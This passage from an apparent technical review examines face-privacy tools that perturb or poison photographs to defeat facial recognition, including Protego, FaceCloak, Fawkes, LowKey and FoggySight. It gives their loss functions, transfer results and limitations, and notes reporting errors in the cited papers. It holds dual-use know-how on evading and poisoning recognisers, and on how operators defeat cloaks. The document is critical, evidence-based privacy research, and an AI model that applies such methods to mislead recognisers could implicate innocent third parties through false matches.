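A mask tends to move all of a user's photographs in the same direction. In the earlier example, the user's two pictures were at 0 and 30 degrees. If a mask turns both by 100 degrees, neither matches a clean photograph any more. But they are still 30 degrees apart, so they match each other with a cosine of 0.87. Anyone who downloads a masked profile picture and searches with it will find the user's other masked pictures.

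Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Protego*, address this with a loss that also pushes masked pictures away from each other. For a small batch of photographs, the method forms a table G of the similarities between their masked embeddings and minimises

−log det G + average similarity between masked and clean versions.

For two embeddings of length one whose cosine similarity is c, the determinant of G is 1 − c². It is 1 when the embeddings are at right angles and approaches 0 as they become identical, so the first term heavily penalises clustering.

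Protego also fits the mask to the pose. It stores the pattern on a flattened map of the face, where each feature, such as the tip of the nose, always has the same position. For each new photograph, a network estimates which point on the map each pixel shows, and the program copies the pattern from that point. This takes 93 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card. The main benefit is visual, since a mask designed for a frontal view can look like a second, ghostly face on a turned head.

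The test treated 20 celebrities as the users, in a set of about 41,000 pictures. For a person with K photographs in the gallery, recall is the share of the first K search results that show that person.

| What carries the mask | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% |
| Only the probes or only the gallery photographs | at most 1.1% |
| Both, with the full Protego method | 18.1% |
| Both, without pose fitting | 20.5% |
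| Both, without the term against clustering | 78.5% |

Without the term against clustering, a user who masks every photo is easier to find than one who masks none. The older masks did poorly when both of the images being compared had them. Across several kinds of filtering and compression, recall stayed between 49% and 63% for Chameleon and between 33% and 45% for OPOM.

Protego's 18% still leaves people quite exposed. For someone with 92 photographs in the gallery, it means about 17 correct results among the first 92, and an investigator may need only one. The recogniser in this test also shared training data or a training method with several of the nine surrogates. With three surrogates and a less closely related recogniser, MagFace, recall fell from 98% to 34%.

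### FaceCloak: a mask from one photograph

Protego and OPOM need a collection of photographs, which the user may not have or may not want to send to the server that computes the mask. Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, need only one. Their system, FaceCloak, works as follows:

1. An image generator called Arc2Face takes the embedding of the user's photograph and produces eight synthetic portraits with varied expressions, lighting, poses and clothing.
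2. The program finds the gallery face nearest to the user and the one farthest away. Over ten steps, it adjusts one mask to bring all eight portraits closer to the far face and move them away from the near one.
3. Most pixels may change by up to 8 levels. The limit rises to 32 in boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, and in finely textured areas where people notice noise less. A learned map also strengthens the mask at the pixels that matter most to the loss.
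4. The user adds the finished mask to any later photograph.

Step 2 takes the two reference faces from the gallery, which a user hiding from Clearview doesn't have access to. The user would have to take them from a public collection instead.

The main tests used two sets, Privacy-Commons and Privacy-Celebrities, each with 500 people and five probes per person. Privacy-Commons adds 10,000 pictures of strangers to the gallery, and Privacy-Celebrities adds 13,233. A probe counts as protected in the top-1 column if the most similar gallery picture shows someone else, and in the top-5 column if none of the five most similar shows the user. The rates below are for masks computed on an ArcFace surrogate.

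| Test recogniser | Commons, top-1 | Commons, top-5 | Celebrities, top-1 | Celebrities, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 90.0% | 86.2% | 82.2% | 76.3% |
| CosFace | 77.2% | 70.1% | 72.7% | 65.6% |
| SFace | 80.5% | 71.7% | 78.9% | 73.2% |
| MobileNet | 82.2% | 76.0% | 86.7% | 83.6% |
| SENet | 85.9% | 77.3% | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| IR50 | 96.9% | 94.7% | 85.1% | 80.6% |
| Average | 85.4% | 79.3% | 80.9% | 75.3% |

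On average, the user still appeared among the first five results for about one in five probes on the first set and one in four on the second. With two other surrogates, the top-1 averages were 86.7% and 88.3% on Privacy-Commons and about 81% on Privacy-Celebrities.

In their comparison with OPOM on Privacy-Commons, Yahn and colleagues list the wrong OPOM figures for the ArcFace surrogate. Zhong and Deng had reported those figures for a different surrogate. OPOM's actual ArcFace figures average 76.5% for top-1 and 67.7% for top-5, which reduces FaceCloak's top-1 lead to about nine points, or four without IR50. The test conditions also differed. FaceCloak had the advantage of being allowed to change some pixels four times as much, but the disadvantage of being tested against a gallery with several photographs of the user instead of one.

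The ablation, which adds the components one at a time, shows that most of the gain comes from the boxes around the facial features. On Privacy-Commons, the basic mask averaged 76.6% for top-1 and 69.2% for top-5. The boxes raised these rates to 85.8% and 79.5%, the learned map to 86.6% and 80.8%, and the extra allowance for textured areas to 86.8% and 81.0%. On Privacy-Celebrities, the complete system scores 87.5% and 83.3% in the ablation but about 81% and 75.5% in the main results, the same as the basic mask in the ablation. The paper does not explain the difference.

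Synthetic portraits were a good substitute for real ones. Masks computed from eight real photographs did slightly better than masks from synthetic portraits on the surrogate, but the two performed equally well on other recognisers. Using more than eight synthetic portraits brought little improvement.

### Makeup transfer

AMT-GAN, from 2022, hides the perturbation in digital makeup. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images while another network learns to tell them from real ones. The generator takes the user's portrait and a reference photograph of someone wearing makeup, and returns the user with that makeup. Training rewards a realistic picture, makeup that resembles the reference, and an embedding close to that of a chosen target person on the surrogate recognisers. *Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Protego's) describes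 an additional module in AMT-GAN that balances visual quality against the strength of the attack. After training, each new photograph takes one pass through the generator.

The user stays recognisable because makeup mostly changes colour and texture and leaves the shape of the face unchanged. But Chen and colleagues report that the method works mainly on female faces. Yahn and colleagues object that makeup is often highly visible and may not suit people who don't wear it. The makeup is also added only to the image file, so it does nothing against a street camera.

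### Text-guided search of a generator's codes

CLIP2Protect, from 2023, lets the user describe the makeup in words. It starts from a pretrained generator G, which turns a code w, a list of numbers, into a realistic face. The program first finds a code w₀ that reproduces the user's photograph. It then searches nearby codes for one that minimises, in simplified form,

L(w) = λ₁[1 − cos(f(G(w)), f(t))] + λ₂L_text(G(w)) + λ₃‖w − w₀‖².

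The first term brings the embedding close to that of the target t. The second uses CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits a text, to make the face match a description such as "red lipstick". The third keeps the code close to the user's own. The weights λ set the balance between the terms.

The generator produces only plausible faces, so every candidate looks like one. Only the third term keeps the face looking like the user's, and a strong pull towards the target works against it. The program must also repeat the search for every photograph.

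### Diffusion methods

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. To edit an existing photograph, a program first runs the process backwards to find noise that would produce it. The program then generates the picture again from that noise, making changes during the steps.

DiffAM (2024) uses such a model for makeup. One module removes any existing makeup, and another applies new makeup that also moves the embedding towards a target. Text prompts define the difference between a face with makeup and one without. DiffProtect, first released in 2023, works without makeup. It converts the face into a code for its broad visual features and optimises that code against the surrogates, while constraining the features to stay close to the original. Adv-CPG (2025) generates a customised portrait instead of retouching the photograph, and Yahn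 and colleagues find that this alters the original significantly.

Flux-Guard, from 2026, is for people who want to edit their portrait anyway. It combines the edit and the protection in one run of the image generator FLUX:

1. The program runs the photograph backwards through the model in 25 steps and stores internal signals that describe the structure of the face.
2. During the first steps of the new generation, it inserts these signals so that the layout of the face stays the same.
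3. It then applies the user's text instruction, for example to add glasses, inside a selected region. Everything outside follows the stored path.
4. In the last five steps, it makes ten small changes per step to the picture's internal code, which bring the face closer to the target's embedding on three surrogates.

A weight ω on the identity loss controls the final stage. It falls from 1 towards 0.05 as the picture differs more from an unprotected version of the same edit. With the published settings, ω is 0.89 at a measured distortion of 0.2, 0.53 at 0.3 and 0.16 at 0.4, so the attack weakens when the damage starts to show. Because distortion is measured against the edited portrait rather than the original photograph, the weight does not correct an edit that has made the user look like someone else.

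### Published rates compared

Most of these methods are evaluated on impersonation using CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits, and the four standard recognisers, with one held out at a time. The table combines two compilations from 2026. The last column gives the approximate typical change per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, converted from the published signal-to-noise ratios.

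| Method | Success in Yahn and colleagues | Success in Wang and colleagues | Typical change, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | – | 10.4% | 0 |
| TIP-IM (noise) | 46.8% | 53.1% | 6 |
| AMT-GAN | 29.5% | 44.8% | – |
| CLIP2Protect | 61.2% | 61.9% | 28–29 |
| DiffAM | 75.6% | 75.9% | 25–29 |
| DiffProtect | 59.6% | 58.5% | 14 |
| Adv-CPG | 79.3% | – | 8 |
| FaceCloak, recomputed for each photograph | 82.9% | – | 6 |
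| Flux-Guard | – | 86.5% | 15 |

Wang and colleagues set the thresholds for a false accept rate of 1%, yet the first row shows that unaltered portraits matched their assigned targets 10.4% of the time on average, and 23.1% on MobileFace. Some of the matches behind every success rate in their column would therefore have occurred without any protection method. The two compilations' figures for AMT-GAN also differ by 15 points, and researchers have since corrected the published scores for both AMT-GAN and DiffAM.

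Success is much lower when the target must rank first in a search. Wang and colleagues ran 500 probes against a gallery of 500 pictures of the same people and the four targets. The target ranked first for 58.5% of Flux-Guard's pictures, 33.0% of DiffAM's, 21.4% of CLIP2Protect's and 15.0% of DiffProtect's. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the user ranked first instead.

These figures don't support the idea that a natural-looking edit transfers better than noise. Flux-Guard has the highest rate, but FaceCloak's noise beats DiffProtect, Adv-CPG and every makeup method in the table. An edit can offer a better-looking picture, but even that is hard to measure. DiffAM's structural similarity is 0.88 in one compilation and 0.59 in the other. Adv-CPG changes colour values little on average, yet it comes last of seven methods on three measures designed to approximate human judgements of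 similarity.

None of these measures shows whether a friend would recognise the person. Bright lipstick lowers structural similarity a good deal but leaves the person recognisable, while a slightly different jaw or eye shape may hardly affect the score and still make the portrait look wrong. Noise within 8 levels is safest because it cannot move a facial feature. Makeup that keeps the shape of the face is next safest. Searching a generator's codes or generating a new portrait is riskiest, since both can alter the features people recognise each other by.

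For someone with many photographs and an ordinary phone, a personal mask is the only practical choice among these methods. The phone only has to add the mask to each picture, although Protego's pose fitting needs more computing power. Flux-Guard runs a large generator backwards and forwards for every portrait and makes 50 further optimisation steps, each of which decodes the image. A user without a powerful graphics card would have to send every unprotected photograph to someone else's server. That may be acceptable for one profile picture, but it defeats much of the purpose of protecting a family album.

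### When the match points to somebody else

Impersonation makes the recogniser return the wrong identity, which can be that of a real person. In Wang and colleagues' test, 1,000 portraits share four targets, so each target stands in for about 250 people. If users did the same with a real search service, strangers' pictures would turn up under the target's name. If the police ran the search, the target could become a suspect because of a photograph they have never seen. The user could also get into trouble if, for example, the target is wanted by the police.

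Dodging doesn't fully avoid the problem. Chameleon has no target, but a system that always returns its best match still has to return someone. Chow and colleagues simulated the actor Bradley Cooper masking his gallery pictures. Given a probe of him, three of four unseen recognisers returned the same other actor. The same happened with a probe of the actress Morena Baccarin. An investigator who checked the result with a second recogniser could easily take this agreement as confirmation.

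TIP-IM suggests using consenting people or computer-generated faces as targets, which reduces the harm. A generated face belongs to nobody, but in a gallery of billions some real person will probably resemble it closely enough to match. Diversity Mask, a 2024 method described by Zhang and colleagues, keeps different users from converging on the same decoy identity. This spreads the false matches over more people but doesn't reduce the number of matches. Protego had a similar effect in one published example, where the first results for a masked picture of Cooper showed four different actors.

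To avoid harming anyone else, a user needs an embedding that matches no one above the threshold. The user can aim for this with the dodging loss alone, but whether a search returns no matches also depends on the operator's threshold and on who else is in the gallery.

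## Fawkes: poisoning the photographs a classifier learns from

Evasion doesn't help when the probe is a clean picture from a street camera or a stranger's phone. Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago, addresses this case by poisoning the training data. The user cloaks every photograph before posting it. If an operator later trains a classifier on the posted photographs, the classifier learns the wrong location for the user among the embeddings and assigns new, unaltered pictures of the user to someone else.

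*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the user has an ordinary computer and their own feature extractor, which may differ from the one the operator's classifier uses. A single cloaked picture is not meant to hide anyone. Capetowner's *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition* (2020), a copy of a New York Times story, makes this point because people easily mistake Fawkes for an evasion tool.

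### From target to cloak

Fawkes first chooses a target, a person whose face the extractor places far from the user's. It picks K people at random from a public collection of faces and averages each person's embeddings to get a centre Cₖ. It then selects

T = argmaxₖ minₓ ‖f(x) − Cₖ‖,

where x runs over the user's photographs. In words, the program finds the distance from each candidate to the user's nearest photograph and takes the candidate for whom this distance is largest. Suppose the user has two photographs. Candidate A is at distances 0.9 and 1.3 from them, and candidate B is at 1.1 from both. The averages are equal, but Fawkes chooses B, because one of the user's photographs is already fairly close to A.

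The program then computes a separate cloak for each photograph. It picks a random picture x_T of the target and looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖f(x_T) − f(x + δ)‖, subject to DSSIM(x, x + δ) ≤ ρ.

This applies the impersonation objective from evasion to photographs that the operator will train on. Fawkes moves the photographs toward a shared target so that the classifier learns one consistent wrong location. If it only pushed each photograph away from its clean version, they might scatter in different directions. Janssen and Carton (2021), in *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, later found some benefit from sharing a target on Microsoft's recogniser. It still identified the person every time, but its average confidence in the correct identity was 88.9% when all the cloaks shared a target and 92.6% when they had separate ones.

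Fawkes limits the change to each photograph using a perceptual measure called structural dissimilarity (DSSIM), which equals (1 − SSIM)/2, where SSIM is structural similarity. The experiments used a DSSIM budget of ρ = 0.007, which corresponds to an SSIM of at least 0.986.

The optimiser handles this limit as a penalty. It minimises

‖f(x_T) − f(x + δ)‖ + λ max(DSSIM(x, x + δ) − ρ, 0)

over 1,000 steps. Within the budget, the second term is zero and the program attends only to the embedding. Beyond it, the cost grows with the excess. If λ were 1,000, a DSSIM of 0.006 would cost nothing and one of 0.010 would add 3 to the loss. A larger λ makes the program keep more strictly to the budget.

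This budget limits a score for the whole picture, whereas most evasion methods let each pixel change by at most 8 or 16 levels. The program can therefore make a few strong changes where they move the embedding most, but the face can look bad even when the score is low. At the strongest setting of an early version, Janssen and Carton saw blue spots that looked like bruises.

### Where a clean photograph lands

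Imagine that embeddings have only two coordinates and that the recogniser returns the name on the nearest stored photograph. The user's clean pictures fall around (0, 0). Ben's stored photograph is at (3, 0) and Carla's is at (0, 4). Fawkes picks a target at (10, 10) and moves the user's posted photograph most of the way there, to (8, 8). A camera then takes a clean picture of the user, which lands at (0.5, 0).

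| Stored photograph | Position | Distance from the new picture |
|---|---|---|
| User, if posted without a cloak | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| User, if posted with a cloak | (8, 8) | 11.0 |
| Ben | (3, 0) | 2.5 |
| Carla | (0, 4) | 4.0 |

Without the cloak, the recogniser returns the user, but the cloak makes Ben's photograph the nearest, so the recogniser returns Ben instead. If the recogniser also requires a distance below 1, it returns nobody, which hides the user just as well and avoids a false match to Ben.

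This calculation doesn't use the target's photographs. The program uses them to decide where to move the user's pictures, and the recogniser doesn't need to have stored any of them. Protection depends on the posted photographs being far enough from the clean ones that somebody else's are closer. In Shan and colleagues' tests, protection improved as they added more people to the recogniser, which fits this explanation because a crowded database is more likely to contain someone who resembles the user.

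The recogniser can still mistake the target for the user, so Fawkes, like impersonation, can get a stranger into trouble. If a camera's photograph of the target maps to (10, 10) and the database has no picture of them, the nearest entry is the user's cloaked photograph, at a distance of 2.8. A target whose own photographs are in the database is safer, because those would normally be nearer.

A trained classifier draws boundaries between groups of photographs rather than measuring distances to individual ones. If its only examples of the user are cloaked, nothing in its training data leads it to assign the region around (0, 0) to the user's name. The difference between the two methods matters once a clean photograph gets into the collection.

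### Tests with known and unknown extractors

Shan and colleagues trained two network designs, DenseNet and Inception-ResNet, on each of two face collections, VGGFace2 and WebFace. The four resulting extractors stood in for the user's and the operator's. The people to protect and the others in the recogniser came from two further collections of public figures, PubFig and FaceScrub. In each run, the researchers cloaked one person's training photographs, trained the operator's classifier on these and everyone else's clean ones, and tested it on clean photographs of that person.

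In the easy, white-box case, where both sides used the same extractor, the protection rate was close to 100% at a budget of 0.007.

Ordinary cloaks did noticeably worse when the user's and the operator's extractors differed, for example when the user had a DenseNet trained on VGGFace2 and the operator had an Inception-ResNet trained on WebFace. To fix this, the researchers used adversarial training on the user's extractor, repeatedly computing small perturbations that made the network fail and training it to give the right answer anyway. Cloaks from such "robust" extractors reached protection rates of at least 95% on the other extractors.

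A network trained to resist perturbations is better for computing cloaks than an ordinary one. A cloak computed on an ordinary extractor can rely on that network's peculiarities, which the operator's network doesn't share. Adversarial training largely prevents this. To move a robust extractor's embedding, the cloak has to alter broader features of the face, which other networks are more likely to use as well.

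Some operators may train the whole recogniser from scratch, with the cloaked photographs among the training data. The extractor can then adapt to those photographs, which it can't do when the operator trains only a final layer. Robust cloaks again protected more than 95% of test photographs. But the cloaked person was only one among thousands in the training set, so this result doesn't show what would happen if a large part of the population used Fawkes.

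### Three commercial services

Shan and colleagues also tried Fawkes on three recognisers whose networks they couldn't inspect: Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and Megvii's Face++. One author supplied 82 photographs of themselves. The team cloaked 50, uploaded them to each service as training pictures under the author's name, and asked the service to identify the person in the other 32, which were uncloaked.

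| Service | Protection rate, ordinary cloaks | Protection rate, cloaks from a robust extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Face | 100% | 100% |
| Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

The first column shows that transfer can be unpredictable. The same kind of cloak hid the author in all 32 photographs on Azure, 11 on another service and none on Face++, so testing only on Azure would have misled a user about Face++.

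The "100%" that made Fawkes famous comes from the second column, which is based on photographs of one author. Even if the 32 photographs were independent trials, 32 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9% for that author. Results for one person also provide little information about how the rate varies between people. The experiment gave the services only cloaked photographs of the author, a condition that few people with an online past can meet.

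### When some of the photographs are clean

Shan and colleagues tested this condition by mixing clean photographs of the protected person into the operator's training data. Once more than 15% of that person's photographs were clean, the protection rate fell below 39%. Both sides used the same extractor, so poor transfer did not cause the drop.

Public advice about Fawkes was more optimistic than the experimental results. In UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, Shan recommended that people with many old photographs online post more cloaked ones, and explained that the tool works when cloaked images outnumber uncloaked ones. In the experiment, however, protection had already mostly failed when 20% of the photographs were clean, even though cloaked ones outnumbered them four to one.

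Dilution also takes a lot of photographs. A person with 100 clean pictures online would have to post 567 cloaked ones to bring the clean share down to 15%, and each clean picture a friend added would require about six more. Even then, they would only be at the point where the rate drops below 39%.

The 15% figure applies to a classifier that weighs all of a person's photographs together. A recogniser that looks for the nearest single photograph is harder to poison. In the example above, one clean picture at (0, 0) identifies the user, however many cloaked ones are stored at (8, 8). Later tests by other researchers confirmed that one clean photograph can undo the protection. This may be why Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, could tell the Times that Fawkes did not interfere with his company's app, which already had billions of images. Ben Zhao, one of the professors behind Fawkes,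 replied in UChicago News that other people's pictures don't affect a user's cloak, which is true, but the user's own old pictures can still undo its protection.

### A second account under another name

Since the user can't remove every clean photograph, Shan and colleagues proposed a way to counteract those that remain. The user opens a second account under an invented name, which the paper calls a Sybil account after the security term for false identities. There the user posts pictures of a different person, perturbed so that their embeddings move to where the user's clean photographs lie. A cloak works in the opposite direction, moving the user's own pictures away from that region.

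Suppose the operator has a clean photograph of the user with an embedding at (0, 0), and the second account, in the name of "Dana", has posted a picture with one at (0.4, 0.1). The new camera picture, at (0.5, 0), is 0.5 from the user's clean photograph but only 0.14 from Dana's, so the recogniser returns "Dana". A trained classifier has to divide the same region between the two names, and it can assign much of it to the invented one.

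With one Sybil account, the protection rate stayed above 87% as long as clean photographs made up less than 31% of the operator's pictures of the user, and above 80% when half were clean. Both rates are far higher than without the account, but they again come from tests in which the user and the operator had the same extractor. For cases where the operator's extractor is unknown, the researchers optimised the Sybil pictures on all four of their extractors at once, which gave lower but still useful protection on each.

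The remedy works only if the operator scrapes the second account and files it as a separate person, and a social network that enforces a ban on fake accounts may delete the account first. The remedy also helps less against a search service that lists every match above a threshold, because the user's clean photograph still appears in the list, below Dana's.

### Blurring, compression and detection

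An operator might try to destroy cloaks by processing the scraped photographs before training. Shan and colleagues tested three simple ways of doing this:

- Gaussian blur lowered the recogniser's normal accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, while the protection rate stayed above 98%.
- Random noise had a similar effect, damaging recognition of everybody without removing the cloaks.
- JPEG compression did weaken the cloaks, but it reduced normal accuracy even more.

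These are generic operations that affect the face and the cloak alike, so the results say little about methods designed to remove a cloak.

An operator who also used adversarial training was a more serious problem. When the operator's extractor was much more robust than the user's, the protection rate fell to 64%. The user could recover some of this protection by raising the DSSIM budget before posting, but this made the changes more visible.

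The operator could also look for people who use cloaks, then discard or replace their photographs. Most methods for detecting poisoned data search for a few odd examples among many normal ones, so they have nothing to compare against if all of a person's photographs are cloaked. But an operator who also has the target's photographs can notice that two different-looking people have nearly the same embeddings. The researchers found that they could hide this similarity by stopping the optimisation early, with 20% of the original distance to the target left, which gave a protection rate of 96%.

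A mix of clean and poisoned photographs is another clue, because the person's embeddings form two separate clusters where most people's form one. A user can bring the clusters closer together by choosing a target at an average distance instead of the farthest one. That makes detection harder but reduces the separation that the protection depends on.

### Microsoft's recogniser and version 1.0

Version 0.3.1 of the downloadable program ran for fewer steps than the 1,000 used in the paper's experiments. According to Janssen and Carton, its weakest mode had a DSSIM budget of 0.002 and took 20 steps, the middle mode 0.005 and 200 steps, and the strongest 0.008 and at most 500. Only the strongest mode had as large a budget as the paper's. The developers wanted to limit waiting times and visible damage. On a 2015-era laptop, the weakest mode still took 90 seconds for one photograph and 160 seconds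 for ten, including about half a minute to start up.

Complaints about appearance had also shaped the early versions. The Times reporter's cloaked family photographs came out badly distorted, partly because Shan had set the changes as high as possible. Version 0.3 then introduced a new way of choosing targets, which made visible artefacts much less likely, according to *Fawkes*, Safety CLI's record of the software package.

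A bigger problem was that the cloaks stopped working on Microsoft's Azure service. According to Wenger (2023), *Reclaiming Data Agency in the Age of Ubiquitous Machine Learning*, the developers of a related tool, LowKey, told the Fawkes team about this some six months after the release. The team confirmed it, as did Janssen and Carton independently. In the spring of 2021 Wenger told MIT Technology Review that the team didn't know what had happened. By 2023 her explanation was that Microsoft had used the openly available Fawkes code to train its recogniser against the cloaks. The evidence for this was indirect but fairly good, because cloaks made with a private extractor that Microsoft had never seen still worked.

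This undermines an argument Zhao made in August 2020. Ton-That had suggested that Clearview could train its recogniser on cloaked pictures. Zhao answered that this would corrupt the recogniser, because the company could not tell which of a person's photographs were cloaked. But an operator can make its own cloaked photographs instead of finding them on the web. It can run the free program on clean photographs of people it has already identified, and train on the results with the correct names.

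Version 1.0 followed in April 2021. Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023) reproduces the release notes, which list three main changes:

- ArcFace models, then among the best face recognisers, replaced the older extractors.
- The program now selects at random which models it uses for a cloak, so its output is less predictable.
- The code moved to a newer version of the TensorFlow library and became considerably faster.

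Behance's *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, a copy of the MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update made Fawkes work against Azure again. The update did not protect photographs already posted with the old cloaks.

Wenger concedes in her dissertation that such tools "are not provably secure" and that operators can adapt to them. She still argues for using them because they raise the cost of unwanted recognition, perhaps enough for operators to look for easier targets, and allow time to develop better technical and legal protection. She adds that nobody has estimated the extra cost per user. Without that estimate, her argument is hard to judge, particularly when a company can train a recogniser against Fawkes once and apply it to everyone's photographs.

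### Downloads and upkeep

Fawkes quickly became popular. UChicago News reported nearly 100,000 downloads by 3 August 2020. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) gives more than 500,000 by April 2021 and over 840,000 by May 2022, the last figure the developers published. Downloads don't show how many people cloaked their photographs consistently. Fawkes has no phone version, so users have to move each picture to a computer before posting it.

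Fawkes is still available but no longer under active development. The latest package is version 1.0.4. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code was last changed on 2 August 2023, and the project had 42 open issues in March 2025. The developers have moved on to Glaze, which protects artists' styles from image generators, and Nightshade, which poisons the generators' training data. Anyone who installs Fawkes now therefore gets cloaks computed using face recognisers from about 2021.

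Shan (2025), in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, nevertheless introduces Fawkes as effective "even under countermeasures" and free of visible distortion. The chapter that follows reprints the 2020 experiments, which support the claim of effectiveness for the countermeasures tested at the time. They can't support it for later recognisers, and Wenger's account of Azure is direct evidence against it. Janssen and Carton's pictures count against the claim that Fawkes leaves no visible distortion.

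BGR suggests that users check the tool by asking a chatbot whether a cloaked photograph and its original show the same person, but that would test evasion. To test Fawkes, a user would have to enrol only cloaked photographs in a recogniser and then submit clean ones, as Shan and colleagues did. A second run with a few old, clean photographs in the enrolled set would be closer to most people's situation.

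## Poisoning search galleries and training sets

Fawkes assumes that the operator trains a classifier on the user's photographs, but a face-search service only stores their embeddings. Three other designs target different parts of a recogniser. LowKey corrupts the user's own entries in the gallery, while FoggySight instead surrounds them with misleading ones. Unlearnable images interfere with the network's training.

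### LowKey: moving the user's gallery entries

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, describe a web tool that alters photographs before the user posts them. It has no target identity and simply moves each embedding away from its clean position. For a photograph x, the program looks for the altered version x′ that maximises

(1/2n) Σᵢ [‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖²] − α LPIPS(x, x′).

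Here f₁ to fₙ are the surrogate extractors, A finds the face and aligns it to 112 × 112 pixels, and G is a slight blur. LPIPS measures the visible difference between two pictures by comparing their internal features in an image-recognition network. The weight α sets the penalty for visible change, and LowKey has no fixed perturbation budget. The program takes 50 steps along the sign of the gradient.

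The program backpropagates through A, so it can work on a photograph of any size and still shape the aligned crop that the recogniser receives. It measures LPIPS over the whole photograph, which prevents a visible box around the face.

The blur term discourages fine noise that an operator could smooth away. To test this, the researchers blurred every picture before recognition. Eight extractors ranked the right person first for at most 1% of probes with the term, compared with 13% to 23% without it.

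The four surrogates in the ensemble are 152-layer IR and ResNet networks, with each design trained once with the ArcFace objective and once with CosFace. Perturbations transferred best between networks of the same design, so mixing designs covers more unknown recognisers. When the perturbation was computed on a single 50-layer IR network instead, a 152-layer ResNet trained with the other objective still ranked the right person first for 12% of probes and in the first 50 results for 53%. With the ensemble, four 50-layer networks outside it ranked the right person first for at most 0.4% of probes and in the first 50 for 2% to 4%. All of these networks had trained on the same five million photographs, so the test covers transfer to a different design but not to different training data.

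### Rank-1 and rank-50 results

Rank-k accuracy is the share of probes for which the right person appears among the k most similar gallery pictures. Cherepanova and colleagues criticised the Fawkes experiments for reporting only the top match, because police often compile a list of suspects.

The main test used over 100,000 photographs of 530 public figures. One hundred of these people were chosen as users, and all of their gallery photographs were altered, then searched using unaltered photographs of them. The gallery for Amazon's system, but not Microsoft's, also contained a million pictures of strangers. A smaller test used full-size photographs of ten people.

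| Gallery photographs of the users | Amazon, rank-1 | Amazon, rank-50 | Microsoft, rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test: clean | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Main test: Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Main test: LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Full-size: clean | 89.0% | 98.5% | 86.0% |
| Full-size: LowKey, 20 steps | 34.0% | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| Full-size: LowKey, 50 steps | 11.0% | 32.5% | 0.0% |

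Fawkes removed some users from first place in Amazon's search results but hardly any from the first 50. LowKey removed users from both in the main test, but with full-size photographs Amazon still listed the right person for a third of probes. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute this to the services' unknown detection and rescaling steps, which alter large pictures more.

The number of photographs also matters. The ten people had 17 gallery photographs each on average. When the researchers kept only five, Amazon's rank-50 accuracy fell from 32.5% to 11%. A simple model fits this drop: if each protected photograph independently has a 2.3% chance of reaching the first 50, the chance that at least one does is

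1 − 0.977¹⁷ ≈ 33% with 17 photographs and 1 − 0.977⁵ ≈ 11% with five.

With 100 photographs it would be about 90%. That extrapolation is unreliable because it is based on only ten people, but it suggests that a protection rate measured on small galleries overstates the safety of someone who posts every week.

Saving the pictures as JPEG files weakened the protection only slightly, raising Amazon's rank-50 accuracy in the main test from 2.4% to 3.8%. Making the changes less visible, by raising α from 0.05 to 0.08, increased the figure to 17.2%. At the normal setting, LowKey changes the skin's texture and adds spots, and its developers concede that invisible protection against good recognisers may be impossible.

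### FoggySight: crowding the search results

In the LowKey tests, every gallery photograph of a user was altered. Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020), in *FoggySight*, assume instead that the service already holds clean ones. They first tested how well a user could protect themselves alone. When the user altered all of their gallery photographs, a clean probe returned at least one of them in the first 100 results only about 10% of the time. When a quarter of the photographs stayed clean, the rate rose steeply.

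They propose having other people, called protectors, post decoys. A decoy is a photograph of the protector, posted under the protector's name but altered so that its embedding is close to those of the person who needs protection. The protector computes the alteration in the same way as an impersonation perturbation, with a target embedding v. The second account that Fawkes's developers proposed works the same way, except that one person posts all the photographs.

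Suppose the gallery holds two clean photographs of the user, at 12 and −25 degrees, and a probe is at 0. Five protectors have posted decoys at 4, −2, −5, −9 and −11 degrees. All five are closer to the probe than either photograph of the user, so a service that shows five results returns five other names. If the next probe is at 15 degrees, the clean photograph at 12 is the closest, and the user comes first in the results.

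The protectors therefore have to choose v well. Evtimov and colleagues compared four choices:

- A single photograph of the user, the same for all protectors, worked badly. The user still came first for 80% to 90% of probes.
- A randomly chosen photograph of the user for each decoy worked best for short lists. The user came first about 20% of the time. With 100 results, at least one of the user's photographs always appeared.
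- The average of the user's embeddings left the user in first place more often, by 10 to 20 percentage points, but hid them better in long lists. It also needed the fewest decoys.
- Random points scattered around that average did no better than the average itself.

These tests used 19 people, with 50 clean photographs each, and gave the protectors full access to the recogniser.

### How many decoys, and who posts them

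Evtimov and colleagues report that two to four decoys are needed for every clean photograph of the user when the people making them have access to the recogniser. Elsewhere in the paper, they say it takes at least five to bring the user's share of first places below 50%. Many more are needed without access. On Microsoft's Azure service in 2020, it took 36 decoys per clean photograph to reduce correct identification below 10%. Azure returned only its best match, so this result doesn't show how well decoys work against longer lists.

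The decoys for Azure also needed a much higher limit on pixel changes, ε = 0.5, where 1 is the standard deviation of the image's colour values. For a photograph with a standard deviation of 60 levels, this allows changes of up to 30 levels, about twice a common limit for evasion. The researchers considered the effect on picture quality minor but did not ask any users.

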